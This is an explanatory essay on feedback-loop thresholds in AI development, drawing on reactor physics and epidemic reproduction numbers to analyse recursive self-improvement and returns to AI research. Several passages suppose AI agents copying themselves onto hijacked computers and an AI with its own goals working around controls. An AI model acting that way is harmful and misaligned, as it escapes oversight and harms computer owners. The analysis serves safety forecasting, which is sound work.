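# Feedback loops that cross a gain of one as natural thresholds in AI development

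## What it means for a feedback loop to have a gain above one

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies release new systems every few months, each usually somewhat more capable than the last. Many researchers think that systems beyond some level of capability would be dangerous because people might lose control of them, but few agree on where that level lies. When capability rises in small steps, it is hard to see which step to refuse. The next system resembles the current one, which has caused no disaster, and it will probably earn its maker more money. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt AI development, compare this to climbing a ladder in the dark in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*). Each rung below the top pays an AI company five times as much as the one before, the top rung kills everyone, and nobody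 knows where the ladder ends.

The steps do not always come at an even pace. OpenAI recently published a measure of how well 13 of its models since 2022 predict a fixed sample of the company's own code after the first stage of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores. The error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. This is a large change in the speed of progress, but it gives no reason to stop at one value of the error over another.

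Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed "common limits" that would rest partly on this measure. Each company would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026), writing for the rival company Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on this one. The score does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Whatever measure the companies choose, someone would still have to decide where to set the limit.

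A limit of this sort is a *conventional cutoff*, a line that people agree to draw at a point where nothing in the system changes. The amounts of training computation specified in some laws and company rules are also conventional cutoffs. A *natural threshold* is a value at which a system's long-run behaviour changes in kind, whether or not anyone draws a line there. For example, a pond kept just above 0 °C stays liquid indefinitely, while one kept just below eventually turns to ice.

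AI development might have natural thresholds where a process starts to sustain itself. For example, copies of an AI system might make new copies faster than people delete them, or AI research might speed up because of its own results. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI see their increasingly automated training of new models as close to the threshold of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Jackson, of the US research organisation Institute for Security and Technology, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell such self-improvement from routine AI development. *There is no IQ for AI*, a forum essay, criticises the reassuring belief that everyone will say "that's too much" at some natural point, because people who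 hold it feel little need to act before then. Whether anyone would notice a natural threshold at the time depends on the fairly simple arithmetic of feedback loops.

### The basic model

A feedback loop is a process whose output comes back as its input. Its *gain* is the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies its input, and its *generation time* is how long one trip takes. *Outside input* is anything that enters the loop from elsewhere, such as human researchers, investors' money or, in a nuclear reactor, a separate source of neutrons. A loop is *subcritical* if its gain is below one and *supercritical* if its gain is above one.

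The vocabulary comes from nuclear engineering. In a reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons, and engineers write the gain as k. The US Department of Energy training handbook *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* defines k as the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number lost to absorption or leakage in the generation before. Eight years after the first reactor started up in Chicago, the mathematician Alan Turing compared an idea that a person puts into a machine to a neutron entering an atomic pile, the old name for a reactor (*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, 1950). The disturbance dies away in a pile below the critical size but keeps growing in a large enough one. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical, so that one idea would set off a train of others.

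The simplest version of such a loop needs one rule. In every generation the existing total multiplies by k, and outside input adds 100 units. Take k = 0.5. The total is 100 after the first generation, then 150, then 175, then 187.5, and it creeps up towards 200 without ever passing it. Each batch of 100 leaves 50 descendants, then 25, then 12.5, so old batches fade while new ones arrive, and the total settles where the loss in each generation equals the 100 units coming in. If the settled total is N, then N = kN + 100, which gives

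N = 100/(1 − k).

The total, 100/(1 − k), is 200 for a gain of k = 0.5, 1,000 for k = 0.9 and 10,000 for k = 0.99. The formula doesn't apply when k is 1 or above, because the total keeps growing.

Reactor operators rely on this result. DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication Factor* gives the example of a shut-down reactor with a gain, k, of 0.6 and a source that supplies 100 neutrons per generation. The total number of neutrons rises from 100 to 160, 196, and 218, and eventually levels off at 250, or two and a half times what the source supplies. At k = 0.986, the total levels off at 71.4 times what the source supplies, according to DOE's *Effect of Reactivity Changes on Subcritical Multiplication*. A loop with a gain below one can therefore be large, and can grow a great deal as its gain rises, so its size alone does not show whether its gain is above or below one.

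The table compares three loops that start at zero and receive the same 100 units per generation. Their gains differ by 1%.

| Generations | k = 0.99 | k = 1 | k = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 956 | 1,000 | 1,046 |
| 100 | about 6,300 | 10,000 | about 17,000 |
| 500 | about 9,900 | 50,000 | about 1.4 million |

After ten generations, the k = 0.99 and k = 1.01 loops differ by about 9 percent, which a crude measurement might miss. After 500 generations, the k = 0.99 loop has almost stopped growing and the k = 1.01 loop is about 145 times larger. The long-run outcome changes in kind when the gain passes one, but growth over any fixed number of generations changes smoothly. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds the same smoothness in a more elaborate model of AI research with a delay. In that model, the growth rate of a small improvement passes gradually through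 zero, so a loop that has just become supercritical can look like ordinary acceleration.

The loop also takes longer to level off as the gain approaches one from below. At k = 0.5 the total comes within 1 percent of its final value in 7 generations. At k = 0.9 this takes 44, and at k = 0.99 it takes 459. Someone watching a loop just below the threshold would see a long, steady climb and have to wait hundreds of generations to learn that it was going to level off.

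Cutting off the outside input would show whether a loop's gain is above one. Without its 100 units per generation, the k = 0.99 loop loses half its total about every 69 generations and heads towards zero, while the k = 1.01 loop keeps doubling about every 70. In practice, nobody wants to remove the researchers or investors to run this test. A growing outside input can also make a subcritical loop look supercritical. If the input grows by 1 percent per generation, the total of a loop with k = 0.5 will grow by 1 percent too, and on a chart it will look just like a k = 1.01 loop. Rapid progress in AI, including the sevenfold change in OpenAI's scores, is therefore poor evidence by itself of a gain above one. Burtsev argues more generally that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for a supercritical loop, since more computing power or more researchers can speed things up without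 changing the gain.

Multiplying these counts by the generation time gives calendar time. Five hundred trips around a loop that takes a tenth of a second last 50 seconds. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, training a new leading AI system, a step in the loop in which AI software helps to make better AI software, takes about three months, and the loop that runs through chip production is likely to have the longest lag. At three months a trip, 500 generations would take 125 years, and a gain of 1.01 would hardly matter to anyone now alive. A gain of 2 would multiply the total sixteenfold in a year. So the threshold separates loops that fade from loops that grow, and the urgency of the growth depends on the size of the gain and the generation time.

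### Growth, acceleration and break-even

Discussions of AI often use "self-sustaining" for several conditions that can hold separately. One is passing the *growth threshold*, the point where a quantity stops dying out and starts to grow without outside input. The basic model describes this threshold, which applies most directly to copies. For example, if an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) can install itself on other computers, the gain of its population is the *reproduction number*, the average number of new copies that each copy adds before it disappears. With a reproduction number of 0.8, a thousand copies dwindle to about 107 in ten generations unless someone keeps launching more. With 1.2, they grow to about 6,200 without further launches.

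Research behaves differently, because knowledge does not die out. Even if AI contributed little to its own improvement, human researchers would still make discoveries. The relevant threshold is therefore the *acceleration threshold*, the point where growth stops slowing down and starts to speed up without added outside input. The loop carries proportional improvements, and its gain is the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when the AI becomes 1 percent better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines "self-sustaining acceleration" in this way, with human labour, training computation and all other outside inputs fixed. When the gain is below one, the technology keeps improving but its growth rate falls. At one, the growth rate is constant, and above one, it rises as the technology improves.

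Economists often express the same condition through the *returns to research*, r, which is how many times the output of AI software research doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and the first doubling of their efficiency takes 12 months, then with r = 0.5 the next doubling takes 24 months and the one after it 48. With r = 1 every doubling takes 12 months. With r = 2 the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months. Efficiency grows in all three cases without any increase in outside input, but the growth rate rises only with r = 2. Steady exponential growth is therefore a sign of a gain above one in a population of copies, but of a gain of exactly one in automated research.

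*Break-even* is the point where revenue equals costs. Below it, an AI agent or an AI company needs outside money to keep running, and above it there is a surplus. The basic model also applies here if all revenue is reinvested. A company that earns 90 cents for each dollar it spends on computing and receives $100 million a month from investors will then settle at spending $1 billion a month. But the owner of a profitable business may take money out. If each dollar of spending brings in $1.20 and only three quarters of revenue goes back into computing, the gain is 0.9 even though the business is well past break-even. Average earnings can also mislead, because growth depends on what the next dollar of spending will bring in, which may be less if the best customers have already signed up.

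One of these conditions can hold without the others. Agents running on hijacked computers could multiply without earning anything, and a profitable agent could pay for its own computing and never copy itself. Neither case would imply that research was accelerating, and research could accelerate inside a company that loses money and tightly controls every copy of its software. An argument that one threshold is near is therefore little evidence about the others unless it also explains how they connect.

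### Why a gain changes, and what it belongs to

The basic model keeps k fixed, but in real loops it changes. Suppose each copy of the agent in the earlier example would produce two more if every vulnerable computer were free. Once half of those computers carry a copy, half of the attempts fail and the reproduction number falls to one. The population levels off there if the computers remain usable. If the owners repair them, the gain drops below one and the population shrinks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, treats this pattern as normal. Exponential growth often describes the start of a process well, but growth slows as it meets a limit, and the full curve is S-shaped.

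In research, easy ideas run short. Burtsev compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, and calls the ratio of the two the recursive reproduction number. In an illustrative version of the model, the difficulty rises without limit as AI approaches the maximum capability that the current approach to building it can reach. If the feedback has a constant strength of 4 on Burtsev's scale (a value chosen here for easy arithmetic), the ratio starts at 2, falls to 1 when AI is halfway to that maximum, and reaches 0.5 at three quarters. The result is a burst of self-amplifying progress that ends by itself. A new scientific idea could raise the maximum and push the ratio above one again. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that self-sustaining acceleration at one time does not imply that it will last, although they would consider even a temporary episode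 notable. A temporary episode does seem notable, since a loop that stays above one for only a few doublings can still carry AI well past the level at which people had planned to pause and check.

A gain also depends on the size and makeup of the system around the thing that is multiplying. The DOE handbook gives two versions of k, one that ignores leakage and one that counts it, because the same fuel can sustain a chain reaction in a large core but not in a small one, where a larger share of the neutrons escapes through the surface. With typical textbook values, each neutron that the fuel absorbs leads to about 1.65 new ones, but the fuel absorbs only about 71 percent of the slow neutrons, and the structure and coolant absorb the rest. Multiplying these two numbers gives a gain of about 1.17, and other losses bring it close to one.

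The reproduction number of an AI agent that copies itself likewise depends on how many computers have weak security and how quickly their owners react, so it can fall after a round of software updates even if the agent hasn't changed. In research, Burtsev separates the gain that an AI system could in principle provide from the fraction that remains after testing, human review and training into a successor system. Suppose the potential gain is 3 and the difficulty of further progress is 2. If half of the potential gain remains, the ratio of gain to difficulty is 0.75, and if 80 percent remains, it is 1.2. A laboratory could cross the threshold by reorganising how it checks and adopts AI-written work, without changing its AI model. This can happen while many people are still involved, if they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. A highly autonomous system can still be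 subcritical if most of its output fails evaluation.

This makes it hard to define the threshold as a score on a test of an AI model. Even a single company may be too small a unit to measure. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements at the same laboratory and, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs, to 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory's own gain is below one, but their combined gain is 1.1. Burtsev proves the general result for any number of laboratories, firms or countries, so an inspector who measured each one correctly but separately could find every gain below one while the gain of the whole field was above it.

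## Reactors and epidemics: thresholds measured from below

Physicists and epidemiologists have both measured gains below one accurately enough to judge how far away the threshold was. This was easier for the physicists, because they could build the loop themselves, in small steps.

### Chicago Pile-1

Enrico Fermi's team started the first controlled, self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. *The First Reactor* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1982) describes the event using the participants' accounts. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) contains the measurements, which the US government kept secret until late 1951.

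The reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide embedded in a regular pattern. Graphite slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium atoms more easily. Each new layer, about four inches thick, raised the gain by reducing the share of neutrons that leaked out.

The team first tested the materials in piles too small to sustain a chain reaction. They put a neutron source at the bottom of a column about eight feet wide and ten feet tall and measured how fast the neutrons thinned out towards the top. A slower decline meant a higher gain. For a pile so large that no neutrons leaked out, the results implied a gain of 1.032 with one brand of graphite, 1.039 with a purer brand, and about 1.07 with uranium metal instead of uranium oxide.

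Fermi later worked out that these tests had understated the gain by 0.003 or 0.004. That is very accurate for a small test, but the finished pile had a gain of only about 1.0006, so the error was at least five times the pile's margin above one. The team knew roughly how big a pile they needed, but not which layer would take it past one. They planned a full sphere and built it inside a tent of rubberised balloon fabric in case they had to pump out the air, which absorbs some neutrons. They needed neither the full sphere nor the vacuum. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's public account of the atomic bomb project, measurements during construction showed that the pile had reached the critical size (where the gain is one) before the sphere was complete.

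Those measurements needed no added neutron source, because uranium spontaneously emits a few neutrons, which gave the loop a weak, steady outside input. Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and every morning they measured its activity. The activity showed the settled total of a subcritical loop, which in the basic model is the outside input divided by (1 − k).

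The total is hard to extrapolate because it rises ever more steeply as k approaches one. Its inverse is proportional to 1 − k, which falls to zero at the threshold, so extending a plot of the inverse against the number of layers predicts the layer where it will reach zero. Fermi also corrected for the pile's size. Even if the materials had a gain of exactly one, the count at the centre would rise with the square of the radius, so he divided the squared radius by the count. This ratio would have stayed constant if the materials had a gain of one, but it fell as the pile grew.

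| Layers | Foil count per minute | Squared radius (cm²) divided by count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no limit | none |

A straight line through the ratios at layers 25 and 36 reaches zero between layers 49 and 50. A line through layers 36 and 45 reaches it at layer 53, and a line through layers 51 and 54 just before layer 56, where Fermi's own curve also put the threshold. The early forecasts were safe because they put the threshold several layers too early. This happened because the curve flattened as it fell. If it had steepened, the same method would have put the threshold too late. The forecast became accurate only because the team repeated it as they built.

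They also had to wait long enough before each reading, because a loop near the threshold levels off slowly. If k is 0.99, the count after 100 generations has reached only 63 percent of its final value. A reading taken then would imply a gain of about 0.984, making the threshold look further away than it was.

Well before the pile reached layer 56, the team slid strips of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, into slots in it. Any one strip could hold the gain below one. They took the strips out once a day to make their measurement, and stopped building at layer 57, about one layer past the threshold.

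Fermi's team crossed the threshold by pulling out the last control rod in steps. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, retells how Fermi pointed to the spot on the chart where the pen would level off after the first pull, and it did. The team pulled the rod out further several more times, and each time the neutron count rose and settled. At 3:25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered it out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that the line would now climb without levelling off. By then the theory had passed several tests at gains below one, in the same pile and on the same day.

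### Delayed neutrons and a threshold just above the first

With all the cadmium out, the pile's neutrons doubled about every minute, which is surprisingly slow. When a uranium atom splits, nearly all the new neutrons appear at once, and in a pile like Fermi's they split other atoms within about a ten-thousandth of a second. At a gain of 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,150 generations, so the neutrons should have doubled in about a tenth of a second.

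The difference comes from delayed neutrons, which *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) puts at 0.6 percent of the total. They come from fragments of the split atoms, which break down further after some seconds. The rest are prompt neutrons. With prompt neutrons alone, the pile's gain would be 1.0006 × 0.994, or 0.9946, and the reaction would die out.

The 1/(1 − k) formula shows how delayed neutrons sustain the reaction. A single delayed neutron starts a chain of prompt ones that averages 1/(1 − 0.9946), or about 185 neutrons, before it ends. About 0.6 percent of these are themselves delayed, so each delayed neutron leads to 1.11 more, after an average wait of about 13 seconds (a textbook value). Growth of 11 percent every 13 seconds doubles the total in about a minute and a half. This rough figure lies between the one minute in Fermi's report and the two minutes that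 Yudkowsky gives for the first run.

A higher gain shortens this quickly. At 1.003 each delayed neutron leads to two more, and at 1.005 to almost six. Just above 1.006 the prompt neutrons reach a gain of one by themselves, so the chain that each delayed neutron starts no longer ends, and growth no longer has to wait for delayed neutrons. Physicists call this point prompt criticality. According to the Los Alamos report *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a slightly supercritical reactor doubles its neutrons in minutes or perhaps seconds, while one that has passed prompt criticality doubles them in a small fraction of a second, which makes the reaction explosive.

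Fermi's operators worked in the narrow band between the two. They pulled the last strip out, waited a few minutes until the reaction reached the level they wanted, and pushed the strip back to about its critical position. They then moved it a centimetre or two occasionally, mostly to compensate for changes in air pressure. This was easy only because the loop still depended on delayed neutrons. The margin above a gain of one mattered as much as the threshold, and the team could stay within it because they had measured where it began.

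### Outbreaks that die out

An infection with a reproduction number (R) below one behaves much like a pile with too few layers. This R is unrelated to r, the returns to research. Animals or travellers bring the infection into a population, it passes through a few people, and it dies out. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, call these outbreaks stuttering chains. Monkeypox spread this way after people caught it from animals, and measles does when someone brings it back to a place where vaccination had eliminated it.

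By the same arithmetic that gives the total of a subcritical loop, the average size of a whole chain, counting the first case, is 1/(1 − R). Turned round, this gives

R = 1 − 1/(average chain size).

Estimating R doesn't require knowing who infected whom. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith used the sizes of transmission chains to estimate R for monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1980 and 1984. Their estimate was 0.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.42, which corresponds to about 1.4 cases per chain on average. These outbreaks also had unusually good contact-tracing records, and an analysis of those records gave the same estimate and interval.

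The number of cases would have been a poor guide to R because it also depends on how many people catch the virus from animals. Recorded monkeypox cases had risen twentyfold since the eradication of smallpox in the late 1970s. If the rate of infection from animals had stayed the same, R would have to have climbed from 0.30 to about 0.965, just below the threshold. If that rate had also risen twentyfold, R need not have changed at all. The average chain size would differ between the two scenarios, at about 29 cases in the first and 1.4 in the second.

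The size of measles outbreaks can warn of falling immunity. A common textbook figure is that a person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune. If 95 percent of people are immune, R is 0.75 and the average outbreak has 4 cases. At 94 percent, R is 0.9 and the average is 10 cases. At 93 percent, R is 1.05 and an outbreak can spread across the population.

Unfortunately, the estimate is least useful where people most need it. The next table is based on the assumption that every case is equally infectious and chains differ only by chance. The fourth column gives the typical error in R when it is estimated from 100 recorded chains.

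| True R | Average chain size | Standard deviation of chain size | Typical error in R | Distance from one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

As R approaches 1, the error in its estimate shrinks, but the distance from the threshold shrinks faster, until the two are about the same size. R is hard to estimate near the threshold because a few chains are very large. At R = 0.99 the average chain has 100 cases, yet about three in four chains have ten or fewer, so the sample average depends heavily on whether the sample includes one of these large chains. Estimating the average size to within about 10 percent takes 43 chains at R = 0.3 and 9,900 at R = 0.99.

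People also differ in how many others they infect, which makes large chains more common at any given R. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found a lot of this variation in the monkeypox data. Given that variation, the largest of 100 chains has a 95 percent chance of staying below 17 cases, and a chain of 31 would almost certainly mean that R had gone up. A conventional model with less variation lowers those thresholds to 10 and 16 cases, so an official who used it would raise the alarm too early, and in one comparison would investigate about five times as many chains. When Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith simulated data with nothing changed from the 1980s, models with too little variation gave false detections of a change 10 to 16 percent of the time, against about 5 percent or less for the model that estimated the variation from the data.

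Missed cases can make the estimate too low or too high. If health workers overlook cases at random, chains look shorter than they are and R comes out too low. If they find only some cases at first but then trace everyone connected to them, they catch most of the large chains but miss many of the small ones, and R comes out too high. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith judge the method fairly robust if surveillance catches at least 80 percent of cases, which they think was probably true for monkeypox in the 1980s but is unlikely for many surveillance programmes.

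The formula also cannot detect an R above one, because a chain has a final size only once it has ended, and the average size of any set of finished chains gives an R below one. If the true value is 1.01, about 98 percent of introductions still die out by chance, and in the simple model these chains have exactly the same distribution of sizes as chains from an infection with R = 0.99. A health department that studied only finished outbreaks would wrongly conclude that the infection was just below the threshold.

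Genetic data can partly get around this problem. Tran-Kiem and Bedford (2024), in *Estimating the reproduction number and transmission heterogeneity*, use clusters of cases whose pathogens have identical genetic sequences. Cases infected after a mutation fall outside the cluster, so a cluster can end while the infection keeps spreading. If 70 percent of transmissions leave the sequence unchanged and R is 1.2, each case adds 0.84 cases to its own cluster on average, so the clusters stay finite although the epidemic is growing. *Estimating Re and overdispersion in secondary cases* (2025) applies the idea to the virus that causes COVID-19, for which laboratories had released more than 16 million full genomes by March 2024. The method needs a good estimate of how often the virus mutates between one person and the next, just as the inverse plot needs a known source of neutrons.

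### Slower recovery near the threshold

In Chicago Pile-1, the neutron level also responded very slowly when a control rod was close to its critical position, which was a warning that did not depend on the size of the count. For one rod, Fermi found a response time of about four hours at one centimetre from the critical position, and the time was inversely proportional to the distance.

This happens because, in the basic model, a disturbance to the total fades more slowly as k approaches one. Mathematicians call this critical slowing down. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues drew attention to it as a possible early warning for lakes, climates and other systems that nobody understands well enough to calculate a threshold.

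Random changes in the outside input constantly disturb the system, so nobody has to do it on purpose. As recovery slows, each value of the total looks more like the one before it. In the basic model with random input, the correlation between one generation and the next is k. The variance (a measure of how widely the total swings) also rises. Compared with its value at k = 0.5, it is about 4 times as large at 0.9 and about 38 times as large at 0.99. An observer can measure both the correlation and the variance without knowing how big the outside input is, which is an advantage over Fermi's method.

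Estimating the gain from the correlation between successive generations has two drawbacks. With a record of 100 generations at k = 0.9, the correlation is uncertain by about 0.04, so a single record can barely separate a gain of 0.9 from one of 0.95. The outside input may also be correlated from one generation to the next. If the loop has a gain of only 0.5, but 90 percent of any change in its input carries over into the next generation, the total will show a correlation of about 0.97, and the gain will appear to be close to one.

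The warning signs can also be absent. A new variant of a virus may raise R from 0.8 to 1.1 in one step, leaving no time near one when anybody could see recovery slow down. Ecologists who tried these signals on field records found both false alarms and missed transitions, so the signals are better treated as a reason to look harder than as a measure of how close a threshold is.

The pile and the monkeypox outbreaks had advantages that a lake lacks. In both, people could watch many small trials end harmlessly, each with a new layer or a new introduction from animals. They also knew the outside input. For Fermi this was the neutrons that the uranium emitted on its own, and for Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith it was the number of people in each cluster who had caught monkeypox from an animal. When Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith instead treated every cluster as a single chain, their estimate of R was too high.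 The mechanism also had to stay the same between trials. The builders of the pile tested each batch of graphite for that reason, and Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith limited their simulations to values of R below one partly because a large outbreak may change how the infection spreads, for example by using up the people who can still catch it.

### The reactor in arguments about AI

Yudkowsky used Chicago Pile-1 in 2008 to argue that AI could improve itself suddenly even if the steps leading up to it were small. Someone who had assumed, without calculating, that 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have put Chicago in danger, because a chain reaction grows exponentially at a gain of 1.0006 but dies out at 0.9994. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because the same neutron process repeats over and over, whereas nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and discoveries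 differ so much that it is hard to count how many one sets off.

A companion essay, Yudkowsky's *Recursion Magic* (2008), describes a loop whose gain stays below one. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and its author can run it on itself. If the first pass makes it 20 percent faster, it has time to find a few more improvements on the next pass, bringing the total to 24 percent. The pass after that brings it to 24.8 percent, and the total levels off at 25 percent. This follows the reactor formula with a gain of 0.2. Yudkowsky puts EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, in the same class. It could modify its own rules of thumb, including the rules for making rules, but its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even with Lenat's help.

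One reader of the 2008 essay objected that Fermi had a tested theory and made a precise prediction from it. This reader thought the economist Robin Hanson was closer to that position in the debate, with a model of past economic growth that made a sudden takeoff of AI unlikely. Another reader replied that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, but agreed that Yudkowsky had not yet produced a mathematical model either. The objection seems fair, because the pile shows that a smooth rise in the gain can produce an abrupt change in behaviour, but does not show what the gain is in AI research.

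In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky accepts most of this. He says he is not arguing by analogy and warns against expecting forecasts as exact as Fermi's. He uses the reactor to sort possible futures into three kinds. With a gain below one, self-improvement fizzles. A gain slightly above one is like that of the world economy in recent decades. In prompt criticality, an AI can put its improvements to work quickly, by rewriting its software or getting more computers, without waiting for new chip factories, which correspond to the delayed neutrons. He also notes that AI is harder to control than uranium, because a reactor's bricks do not push a control rod back out, but an AI with goals of its own might work around an obstacle.

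In the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputed the idea of a sudden jump. Christiano argued that developers try to make AI as useful as they can, so a slightly worse version of any powerful system will exist first and will already be changing the world. Likewise, AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that simple feedback loops do not work like that, because a gain of 0.999 and a gain of 1.001 give hugely different results. Yudkowsky noted that an almost-critical pile did exist before the critical one, but only "one hour earlier".

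Fermi's measurements fit Christiano's point better than that remark suggests. The foil count rose almost 300-fold between layers 15 and 54, and the team followed the rise over many nights. But those early piles produced hardly any power, which was Yudkowsky's point about impact. A weak version came first, but it gave plenty of warning only to people who were measuring neutrons, not to those waiting for a useful power station.

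How much warning the output gives depends on how quickly the gain rises compared with the generation time. In the basic model, with 100 units of outside input and a gain of 0.9, the total settles at 1,000. If the gain then climbs evenly to one over 1,000 generations, the total is about 12,500 when the gain reaches one. If the climb takes ten generations, the total is only about 1,500 at that point, and most of the growth comes after the crossing. One new AI system could be much better at AI research than the last, so the research loop may go round only a few times before reaching the threshold, which favours Yudkowsky's case. Christiano's case is stronger if most of the gain comes from many small improvements in how people and AI systems work together.

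A reactor and an AI research loop also differ in whether the loop changes its own gain. Neutrons did not add bricks to Fermi's pile, so its gain stayed where the team had set it. An AI system that improves AI research may raise the gain of the next round, or use up the easy ideas and lower it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a 2008 argument by Yudkowsky that such a loop should either die out quickly or explode, because only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would keep it in between. The argument assumes that nothing pulls real loops towards the middle. The world economy also feeds its discoveries back into itself, yet it has grown at a roughly steady rate for decades, as Yudkowsky's 2013 paper notes, so some loops of this kind do stay close to the boundary for a long time. Whether AI research would do the same depends on how fast new ideas become harder to find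 as the research effort grows.

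## AI that speeds up AI research: when progress starts to accelerate by itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, so that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues cite the passage as an example of assuming that full automation is enough to accelerate progress, and their models show why it may not be. Better machines do more research, but research uses up the easier ideas first. Progress accelerates by itself only if the added research more than makes up for the remaining problems being harder.

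### The condition for acceleration

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this balance with a deliberately crude example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI system does the work of one researcher and writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is efficient enough for the same computers to run two systems. If the next doubling in efficiency takes six papers, the two systems need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four systems need four and a half months. Progress slows because the work triples each time the workforce doubles.

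If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the infinite series adds up to 8 months. The dividing line between these outcomes is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before, because the workforce also doubles each time.

The general version starts from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a given stock of computers can do with it. Software in this sense covers everything except the hardware, including training methods and data. If E is the research effort at a given time, Jones's model gives

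speed of improvement in A = constant × E^λ × A^(1 − β).

The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work when many work at once. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ = 0.6. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0, a team of fixed size improves A by the same percentage every year. If β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the team's yearly percentage improvement by about 29 percent. A company that relies on human researchers therefore has to keep hiring to maintain its pace. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, it needs 1.78 times as much effort each time A doubles.

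Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of C computers. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so E = C × A. The research needed 1.78 times the effort to keep its pace and got twice the effort, so the next doubling comes sooner. Putting C × A in place of E gives

speed of improvement in A = constant × A^(1 + λ − β),

and the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises with A if λ is greater than β, or in other words if λ/β is greater than one. This ratio is the returns to research, r, because when effort grows steadily, A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of effort. Here r is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. In the example with the papers, where no effort goes to waste, r is 0.63 when the work triples and 1.7 when it grows by half.

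In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University instead uses the exponent 1 + λ − β, which equals 1.1 for the same λ and β. The exponent exceeds one exactly when λ/β does, so both mark the acceleration threshold, but their distances above it are not comparable. For instance, if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, then r = λ/β = 3 and the exponent is 1.4. Ord also writes the exponent as r, so two papers can give different values of "r" for the same loop.

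Cunningham and colleagues derive both forms. The exponent is the gain of the research loop. It is the sum of 1 − β from existing knowledge (0.5 in the example) and λ from the extra automated researchers (0.6), neither of which reaches one alone.

r determines whether the doublings get shorter, but not how quickly. In this model each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last, or 0.93 times in the example. If the first takes a year, the next two take 11.2 and 10.4 months, and A would reach infinity after about 15 years. Halving both exponents, to 0.3 and 0.25, leaves r at 1.2, but A would then take about 29 years to reach infinity.

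Progress below the threshold can also be very fast. Eth and Davidson work out a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold within a year. They compare this to the yearly gain of leading AI systems at the time, including gains from better and more numerous chips.

### When people still do part of the work

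The condition λ/β > 1 assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues extend it to partial automation by multiplying this ratio, r, by two factors. The first is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1 percent more capable, and the second is the percentage by which capability rises when software becomes 1 percent more efficient. Suppose the second factor is 1 and the first is only 0.3, because people still do most of the work. If r is 1.2, the product is 0.36 and growth slows. If r is 4, the product is 1.2 and progress accelerates long before full automation.

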